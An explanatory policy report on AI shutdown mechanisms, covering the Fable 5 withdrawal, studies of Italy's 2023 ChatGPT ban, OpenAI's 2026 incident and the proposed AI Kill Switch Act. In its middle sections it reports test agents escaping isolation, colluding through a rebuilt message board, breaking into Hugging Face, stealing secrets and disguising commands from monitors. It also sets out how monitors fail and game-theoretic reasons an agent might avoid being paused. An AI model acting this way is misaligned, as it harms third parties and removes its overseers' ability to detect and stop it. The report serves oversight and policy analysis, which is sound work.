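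Three days is also a short time to become dependent on a tool. Few companies can have redesigned their work around Fable 5 by 12 June. Withdrawing a model after a year of use might be much more disruptive, even with the same fallback.

### Italy without ChatGPT in 2023

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, four months after its launch, and OpenAI disabled access for users in the country. Service returned on 28 April. At the time, ChatGPT answered questions and wrote pieces of code, but it did not work through long tasks as current agents do. Users' losses in 2023 are therefore a poor estimate of what they would lose under a similar ban now.

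The first study appeared while the ban was still in force. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Only 2.4 per cent of these users published a release on an average day, so the fall was from a small base. Broader measures of output showed no significant change, and neither did users without an affiliation.

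The study suggests that people may have lost time looking for ways around the ban. Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 per cent over the week.

Their revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), reached a different conclusion. It used data on more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison group, and covered four working days on either side of the ban's start. Overall output did not change significantly, but Italian developers closed about a third fewer issues (reports of bugs or other tasks) than usual. Less experienced users, meaning those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, were about 10 per cent more likely to produce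 something in the first two working days of the ban, and projects accepted a larger share of their proposed changes.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing down people who could not spot them, though they cannot rule out that the tool was just a distraction. They cite an evaluation in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. The new paper replaces the old one, so the 50 per cent fall is best ignored as a measure of what users lost because of the ban.

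A later re-analysis suggests the opposite for beginners. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They found that the ban reduced users' combined output of new projects, code contributions and pull requests by 6.4 per cent. The standard error implies a range of roughly 2 to 10 per cent. Output among the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2 per cent and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. The most experienced quarter showed no change. Users in the middle kept up their output but started using 15.2 per cent fewer new programming languages.

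Bonabi and colleagues argue that the earlier paper's window was too short to capture the full effect. But their estimate for the first week alone is a fall of 7.9 per cent, larger than the four-week average, so window length cannot be the main reason the papers disagree. The papers also use different comparison countries, measures of output and definitions of inexperience, which cover about half the users in one paper and a quarter in the other. The evidence for a modest overall loss is reasonable, but it is still unclear whether beginners gained or lost.

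Workarounds complicate both results. Anyone who reached ChatGPT through a VPN still counts as cut off, which makes the measured loss too small. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule this out by using only the first week, when they assume VPN use was low. The search data suggest that many Italians were already looking for VPNs on the first working day, so this check is not very reassuring.

The ban also affected financial analysts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same firms, and that forecast accuracy declined. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, a sign of a less efficient market. An earlier version, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues), found that the gap widened most for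 firms with few institutional investors and little analyst coverage, which suggests that people with fewer other sources of information lost most.

*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) reports that Bertomeu concluded regulators should weigh costs and benefits and consult the public before acting. The studies estimate only what users lost from the ban, not the value of the privacy it protected.

### How much the fallback was worth

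The two interruptions differed in ways that matter for the design of a cutoff.

| | Fable 5, June 2026 | ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What users lost | One model, public for three days | The leading chatbot, public for four months |
| Who lost it | Everyone | Users in Italy |
| What they could still use | Opus 4.8 in the same program, and rival models | A paid coding assistant, and few if any general chatbots |
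| Duration | 19 days | Four weeks |
| Comparison group | Developers who had not used Fable 5 | Developers in nearby countries |

Researchers disagree about which substitutes were available in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the chatbots Claude and Bard stayed accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues give more specific evidence that both launched in Europe later, Bard in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. No one disputes that GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as the user types, remained available. Output fell by 5.2 per cent on projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 per cent on projects in other languages. The smaller drop would be expected if Copilot partly made up for the loss, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

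The value of a fallback is the loss users would suffer without one when a model is withdrawn, minus the loss they suffer with it. Hua estimated only the loss with a fallback. The Italian studies come closer to estimating the loss without one, but for a much weaker technology. Subtracting 1.4 percentage points from 6.4 per cent would be meaningless, because the first figure concerns the share of requests merged and the second the amount of activity. Comparing more similar measures is also inconclusive, because the interval for weekly merged requests after an upgrade, −4.9 to +10.2 per cent, includes an effect as large as the estimated loss from the Italian ban.

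People's behavior during the two shutdowns is more informative. Fable 5 users abandoned the model within a day, mostly continued with Opus 4.8 in the same program, and opened as many requests as before. Italians had to look for another tool or a way around the block. This supports keeping a fallback ready inside the service people already use, though it doesn't measure the benefit.

Fable 5 users had already been relying on the fallback model, Opus 4.8, for some work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of difficult command-line tasks, Fable 5's filters sent one in five runs to Opus 4.8. This is largely why Fable 5 led by only 1.6 points on that test, compared with 10.8 on SWE-Bench Pro.

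When users of a withdrawn model move to its predecessor, they may slow it down or use up its capacity, so a developer planning a fallback needs spare computing power as well as an older model. Hua's method would not detect a slowdown shared by all Opus 4.8 users, because it would have affected both groups and the calculation would have removed it as an effect of the day.

### Science, security and longer shutdowns

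Ordinary coding may be close to the best case for a fallback, because an older model can handle so many coding tasks. Mythos Preview had far outperformed older models at finding security flaws, so a defender who lost Mythos 5 may have lost much more than a programmer who lost Fable 5. But given the backlog of unrepaired flaws, two weeks without new reports may have delayed few patches. The loss would have been more serious for a team dealing with an attack in progress.

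The security specialists who signed the June open letter also warned that the Chinese company Zhipu AI was filling the gap with its GLM-5.2 model, according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). Their warning was expert opinion, given within days of the shutdown. Measuring the harm would require data on attacks, or on flaws that stayed open longer because defenders had lost the model.

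Scientists' losses probably varied by field. Biologists lost little, because Fable 5's filters were already diverting most of their questions. A mathematician stuck on a problem that only the stronger model could solve would have lost more, but a count of merged code would not measure that loss.

Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises the Italian working paper as finding that firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed on the stock market by about 8.7 per cent during the ban. The abstract of the published article does not include this figure. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so four weeks of underperformance does not show that any company cancelled a project.

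Other explanations for the low use of Fable 5 after its return are at least as likely as a loss of trust in the supplier. Anthropic let subscribers spend only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and it had released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June. One developer's custom credit line, which named no model, accounted for more than a quarter of the group's credited requests in that phase. A better test of trust would be whether companies signed contracts with a second supplier.

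Neither interruption lasted long enough to show what happens when a fallback becomes outdated. On 24 July, six weeks after the shutdown, Anthropic released Opus 5, which scored 79.2 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, close to Fable 5's 80.0. If the order had stayed limited to the two original models, programmers would soon have had a near-equivalent. If it had also covered their successors, users would have been left with Opus 4.8, at 69.2 per cent, while Opus 5.5 reached 89.9 per cent in September. The gap would have grown from about 11 points to about 21, larger than any upgrade Hua examined.

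## OpenAI's shutdown procedures after the Hugging Face break-in

The order against Fable 5 may have been a false stop. A clear missed stop followed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company for days before OpenAI noticed. Filters and vetting like those that protected Fable 5's users did not help, because the main model involved was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI employees used.

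### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents with reduced safeguards, in isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they took credentials and copied some private data and code. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

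Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system, but Hugging Face could not identify the model behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's investigators did not discover until 20 July that their agents had collected the same credentials that Hugging Face had reported stolen.

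Hugging Face also ran into a false stop during its response. It tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but their filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and later corrected parts of it. OpenAI first described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", but said a week later that it had never intended to release the model. It also said at first that the agents had broken in to get the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, most of the agents already had the answers but kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring system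 would also check how they had found them.

### Four warnings

The August reports also revealed that the trouble had started in May. OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings before the final shutdown.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
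| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to the cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

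The July rebuild was a partial stop. It wiped the message board, but by the end of 8 July agents had built another and were back on the internet.

The final shutdown was also slow. Between the alert on 19 July and the first stops, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems and gained administrator control of a computing cluster. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped one more version. By comparison, Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 from the public in less than five hours. An operator can withdraw a public service by closing a few access points, but copies of a research model may be running in many separate experiments.

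The shutdown disrupted OpenAI's research but did not interrupt service to its customers. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and moved staff to security work. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI described the disruption as significant but gave no figure.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new procedure starts with automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, along with its actions. Monitoring is now compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For the stronger Astra models it covers all work with tools. An alert then leads to the following steps:

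1. The system notifies security and research staff. OpenAI aims to do this within 30 minutes of the monitor's finding.
2. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. They may end the experiment immediately.
3. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. If nobody responds, the system will terminate the test by itself. OpenAI is still building this part.

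OpenAI is also building tools to halt jobs by type of work, agent or test, and is clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. It eventually wants a graded set of responses, with "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". For now, people decide on shutdowns, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

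Under the third step, responders must pause a test when the monitor rates an alert as severe, unless they can show that the alert is false. On 27 June, the alert was accurate and responders traced its source, but they let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it. They could still let a test continue after an alert that the monitor rates as minor.

The first three steps can take an hour. On 19 July, that would have meant a pause at about 13:00 UTC, before the agents reached the secrets at 14:43. OpenAI also says that its present monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left ample time to stop them. But this claim is based on a test done after the incident. OpenAI improved the monitor it used in its investigation specifically to recognise this incident's behaviour, and future incidents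 may look different.

Monitors also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated.

### The missing logs

Independent researchers could test OpenAI's claim if they had the complete logs. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. They expressed concern that the company had apparently failed to detect and disrupt the attack in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). On 10 August, a group of 29 House members sent OpenAI 23 questions and asked it to publish the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). One question was when OpenAI could have halted the attack and what that would have required.

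OpenAI replied on 31 August but did not provide the logs, referring the members instead to its published reports and the outside investigation. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for publication, and because OpenAI had still not explained how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework.

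The investigators had access to about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI limited their inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR, the research group that led the inquiry, believes a thorough investigation requires access to complete transcripts or test environments.

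OpenAI has reasons to withhold raw logs, which may contain stolen credentials and working attack methods. But it could give an independent body confidential access to all of them. That body could measure how early the new monitors would have caught the attack, and how much harmless work they would have interrupted in the same weeks.

### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Let *p* be the share of runs that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous runs the monitor flags, and *f* the share of harmless runs it flags. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

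*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a developer monitors a million runs a month, of which ten are dangerous. The monitor flags 99 per cent of the dangerous runs and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises about 10 genuine alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 100 is genuine. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of that level would still leave about ten false alarms for every genuine one.

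The amount of work lost depends on what happens after an alarm. The following comparison uses invented figures. It assumes that terminating a run wastes 20 hours of its work and pausing it wastes 10. Staff take 30 minutes to check an alarm, and in that time they clear 80 per cent of false alarms and no genuine ones. The third option adds a second monitor, which passes on 95 per cent of genuine alarms and 5 per cent of false ones.

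| Response to an alarm | Harmless runs stopped per month | Running time lost | Staff time | Dangerous runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminate the run automatically | 1,000 | 20,000 hours | None | 0.1 |
| Page staff, and pause unless they clear it in 30 minutes | 200 | 2,000 hours | 505 hours | 0.1 |
| Cut the agent's outside connections for five minutes while the second monitor checks, then page staff if it agrees | 10 | 184 hours | 30 hours | 0.6 |

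Paging staff instead of terminating runs automatically cuts the lost running time by nine-tenths, and the second monitor cuts most of what remains. Every two months, the second monitor saves about 3,600 hours of running time and 950 hours of staff time, but it also dismisses some genuine alarms, so the developer misses one more dangerous run. That might be a good trade if the missed run only cheated on a test, but a terrible one if it broke into another company.

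The second monitor should therefore be able to dismiss only minor alarms, while severe ones go straight to staff. Under OpenAI's rule an agent may keep working while staff investigate, so it would also make sense to cut its outside connections during the check. If a tenth of the false alarms are severe, agents would lose about 50 hours of running time a month this way. Based on the same figures, fully autonomous shutdown would lose too much running time unless the monitor reserved it for a few very reliable signals.

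Real incidents may be easier to spot than this example suggests, because many agents can misbehave at once. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, 30,000 harmless runs would produce about 30 alarms. If the monitor caught half of 1,200 colluding agents, it would raise another 600. A sudden cluster of that size would be good grounds for halting a whole test.

This reasoning fails if the monitor misses the same things in every agent. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 ten times on 40 simulated attacks. It caught 8 every time and missed 20 every time, so checking those 20 again with the same monitor would not have helped. A second monitor reduces missed stops only if it makes different mistakes and can raise alarms on its own.

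### The off-switch game

In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A pause procedure is of little use if the system can disable it, so researchers have asked whether a capable system could have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human, where a negative *U* means harm. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let her decide. If she knows *U* and decides rationally, she allows the action when *U* is at least 0 and presses the off switch otherwise.

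Acting at once is worth the average of *U*, written E[*U*]. Deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], because the human's veto replaces every harmful outcome with 0. The second value exceeds the first by the probability of harm multiplied by its average size, which is never negative. Deferring is also never worse than switching off, since she allows only actions worth at least 0. The robot therefore never gains by disabling the switch, and it strictly prefers to defer if it thinks both benefit and harm are possible.

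*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a user called Alice. In the first case, the assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. In the second case, the range is −10 to 90, and the assistant is 90 per cent sure she will like the hotel.

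| Range of *U* | Book at once | Ask first | Gain from asking | Wrong refusals that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 44% of good proposals |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% of good proposals |

The last column extends Neth's example to a human who sometimes refuses a good proposal by mistake. If she does so a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth 40.5 × (1 − *e*) in the second case, which falls below 40 once *e* exceeds about 1.2 per cent. A confident assistant therefore has reason to bypass a user who is almost always right. A delay or any other drawback of asking would have the same effect if it reduced the value of asking by more than 0.5.

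Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a system can be right to deny someone an off switch. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler one. But a wrongly confident system will treat competent adults the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot dealing with a human who makes mistakes will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) warns, however, that a robot with too much uncertainty defers so often that it is of little use.

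False alarms can therefore also give an agent reason to avoid being paused. In the example above, staff wrongly pause a fifth of the harmless runs they review. An agent that knows it is under review, and is nearly sure that its work is good, faces an error rate far above 1.2 per cent. In this model, it would have reason to avoid the pause even though it shares its overseers' aims. It would have more reason to defer if there were fewer false alarms or if paused work could resume without loss.

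### When the AI knows more than the human

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two versions the deletion program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

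| | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the program is worth −1 on average, and approve on 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average result is 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4, or 1.75, if the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one. Even a loyal assistant with a perfectly rational user should therefore sometimes act without asking her.

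Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. The AI is guaranteed to defer only when the human knows everything the AI knows, or the AI can tell her all of it. Either condition would have been hard to meet in July, when agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

Neth questions the proof's assumptions that the robot maximises expected value and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Neth also notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to such decision rules. The game shows what a well-designed system would have reason to do, but it is weak evidence about what the models in OpenAI's tests will do.

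### Systems that prefer to shut down

*The shutdown problem* (2024) sets a stricter target. An agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, pursue its goals competently the rest of the time, and never try to cause or prevent a button press. The paper proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent one.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes using an agent whose primary goal is to shut itself down and whose secondary goal is to help people. Developers would put the agent inside two barriers, with an off switch between them. They would make the outer barrier as strong as possible but keep the inner one weak enough for an agent with any worrying ability to get through. The agent would do useful work while it was too weak to reach the switch, and would switch itself off if it became dangerously capable.

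For example, developers could set up a public web page that shuts the agent down if it manages to visit. If the agent gained unrestricted internet access, its best move would be to go straight to that page. If the agents in July had worked this way, reaching the internet would have ended their runs before they attacked anyone.

Unlike the off-switch game, this design doesn't depend on a human noticing the danger or being willing to give up a useful system. Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using it would never create a dangerous AI, on four assumptions:

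- Every dangerous set of abilities lies above a lower level that is enough to get through the inner barrier.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before building anything stronger.
- That system does press the switch at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

All four could fail. Developers may not foresee every dangerous ability, or a model's capabilities may jump past the intermediate level. Training is imprecise, so a model might postpone its shutdown to finish other work, or cause damage on the way to the switch. Conitzer presents no experiment and suggests the design as an addition to other safeguards.

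The design could also cause problems for users. An agent might waste effort trying to trigger its own shutdown, though Conitzer expects developers to be able to limit this. More seriously, people might depend on a system for years before it finds a way to shut itself down. Reverting to an older model would reduce the disruption, but if a change in the outside world had made the shutdown possible, the older model might shut down too.

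The fourth assumption concerns what people do after a shutdown, and it may be the hardest to meet. A developer could strengthen the inner barrier and start again, repeating this until the system is too capable to contain. In July, OpenAI's staff restarted their cyber tests two days after discovering that someone had taken over an internal service, though they had no plan to repeat such a cycle.

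## The AI Kill Switch Act

OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart its July tests. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had stopped two of Anthropic's models using a power designed for exports. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create a shutdown power specifically for AI. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI providers to keep a working means of stopping their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it.

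The bill is still a proposal. In late November it was before the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Otherwise it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu would then be in a stronger position, because his party will control the House and he will chair the party's caucus. *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that he also plans to publish a broader bill on safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year.

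### Whom the bill covers

A company has duties under the bill if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

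Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says that the first condition also covers firms that build systems on somebody else's frontier model. She expects the revenue test to exclude ordinary business users. She also expects most of the burden to fall on model developers, because the means of stopping a model has to be part of the model's own service.

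The definitions leave it unclear whether the tests apply to a company as a whole or to each of its systems. If each system must pass the revenue test separately, the law would not cover a new model until the January after its first year with $500 million in revenue, by which time a successor may have replaced it. Fable 5, for example, went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If a company that qualifies through one system has duties for all its systems of that size, the law would cover a model like Fable 5 from its first day.

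DHS could settle the question, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would do this through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect computer networks and critical infrastructure. DHS must consider the burden on small businesses, abilities relevant to national security, and how companies release their models' weights.

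### Four required abilities

DHS would have to require every covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS has identified as risking a covered incident or a breach of the law or the terms of service
- shut the technology down.

The bill doesn't define the last of these or explain how it differs from stopping inference. Shutting down could mean closing the public service, or it could mean stopping every copy in research and at cloud partners. The second is much harder, as OpenAI learned when it tried to stop its test models in July.

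Only the third ability is selective. The finer measures are in a separate list, which DHS must consider when it writes its rules. They would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident, and would depend on how severe and immediate the risk is:

- throttling the system's speed, user access or computing power
- disabling or restricting one of its abilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
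- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

DHS must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

DHS must consider these measures but doesn't have to require them, so it could review the whole list and still demand only the four basic abilities. That would matter most for the fallback, which a company has to prepare in advance. If the rules don't require one, a company may not have a fallback when an emergency order arrives, and it couldn't build one in a few hours.

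### What counts as an incident

DHS may issue an emergency order once it determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Only one of the four kinds of covered incident requires actual harm.

| Covered incident | Minimum harm |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | None |
| Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend | 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
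| The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | None |

The bill gives four examples of loss of control. A system might disobey instructions in critical infrastructure or another "high-stakes context", change its own safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorised access to its own weights. These do not count if they happen during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's faults) or "other structured testing".

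These definitions could cover quite minor events. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), written by the Act's sponsor, describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a problem with its credentials. The damage was presumably far below $100 million, but DHS could call it a loss of control if it considered a production database a high-stakes context. An agent that edited its own permission settings to finish a task might also qualify. If such incidents happen every week across millions of users, DHS could find a covered incident almost whenever it wanted one. The order must still be proportionate, so a deleted database should not justify closing a whole service.

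The trigger for an emergency order is also narrower than the sponsors' description. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill, DHS may write rules that impose graduated measures in response to a credible risk, but it can issue an emergency order only after an incident. If testers found that a public model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, DHS could not use the emergency power until an incident occurred.

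### From order to appeal

An emergency order would proceed as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, consults the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that an incident has occurred. The bill doesn't require the other two to agree.
2. The Secretary orders action proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This may include any of the four required abilities.
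3. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and telemetry (the records of its operation), tells operators and users how the order might affect them, and confirms to DHS that it has complied.
4. DHS verifies compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. It must also report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for this.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile. DHS has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request fails.
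6. The company has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

A company that lacks the required abilities, or fails to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, risks a fine of up to $2 million a day. The maximum for violating the emergency provisions is $20 million a day. DHS can impose either fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

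The maximum fine of $20 million would deter some companies more than others. A firm that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the fine is almost 15 times its daily revenue. A firm that earned $36.5 billion a year from one model would take in $100 million a day. It could defy an order to shut the model down, pay the fine and still keep $80 million of each day's revenue. But DHS can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and such a firm would find a court order much harder to ignore.

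The bill has no rule for resuming service. It sets no expiry date for an order and no standard for a repaired system, and it doesn't name anyone to approve the restart. The right to reconsideration is a poor substitute because it can lapse before a company has a fix. In the June episode, Anthropic received its order on 12 June and announced its fix on 30 June. Under the bill, it would have had to petition by 14 June and would have had an answer, or a refusal by default, by 19 June. It would then have been left to negotiate privately with officials, as it did with Commerce.

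Only the company that receives an order may petition under the bill, so customers, like the business that sued over Fable 5, would have to rely on some other law.

### The bill applied to the events of June and July

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by both the Hugging Face break-in and the Fable 5 shutdown. But the text on Lieu's website fits neither event well, and its drafting date is 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

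OpenAI's agents evaded restrictions and pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended when they attacked another company. In ordinary use, these actions would probably have met the definition of loss of control. But they took place during a test, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the episode as "an internal evaluation". Broadband Breakfast points out that the exclusion for structured testing might therefore apply, and that one of the models had never been released.

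DHS could reasonably argue, however, that the test ended once the agents were on the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". But the bill also refers to "other structured testing", which it doesn't define or limit to controlled environments. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still running, and still structured, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the exclusion ends when a system affects anything outside its test environment.

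Even if the bill had applied, DHS could not have stopped the attack, which had ended by the time OpenAI's investigators traced it to their own agents on 20 July. The 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI wait until 4 August to report it. The bill would have been more useful after the attack, when DHS could have ordered OpenAI to stop the remaining copies and preserve its records, and subpoenaed the complete logs that House members later requested without success.

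The jailbreak reported for Fable 5 is further from the bill's definitions. Nobody had shown that it led to deaths or to $100 million in damage. The model did not hide anything or resist a shutdown, and the researchers, not the model, got around the safety restrictions. Their work might count as red-teaming, which the bill excludes. DHS could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but by that reasoning almost any misuse would count as a loss of control. On a more natural reading, a jailbreak becomes a covered incident only after somebody has used it to cause serious harm.

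Lieu's op-ed presents the June order as proof that the government needs this law, because officials had no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. That criticism of the order is fair. But even under the bill, officials with the same report would have had no clear power to act. The bill also leaves the export rules in place, so they could have sent the same letter.

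### Open weights, internal models and cheap training

The bill works best for a closed model that a large company sells as a service. It may not cover a company that only publishes weights for others to download, because a download isn't obviously a hosted service or a "similar mechanism". It could cover a cloud company that runs the same model for paying customers, if the company earns enough from doing so. DHS could then stop that company's copies, but not the copies on other people's machines.

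DHS could try to close this gap when it updates the definitions, since it must consider how companies release their weights. But requiring developers to be able to shut down downloaded copies would in effect ban them from publishing the largest models. A decision that important should not depend on how an agency interprets one factor in a list. Lieu seems to be focused on closed models instead. In his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he bases the bill's urgency on unauthorised hacks by "closed-weight models".

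Models that a company uses only internally raise the same uncertainty as new ones. The definition of covered technology depends only on computing power, so a research prototype could qualify if its developer is already covered because of its public products. If each system must meet every test, the prototype is exempt because no outsider can use it. A laboratory with no outside customers is exempt on either reading, however capable its models are. This omission is serious because an internal agent can have access to the developer's servers, weights and security systems, as the agents in July partly did.

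A third gap is that some frontier models may cost too little to train to be covered. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, each dollar buys about 5.8 × 10^17 operations. By Jared Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than 10^26 operations, which would cost about $174 million at that price. A model that used half as many would cost about $87 million, which is below the $100 million threshold, so some of the year's frontier models might have been exempt.

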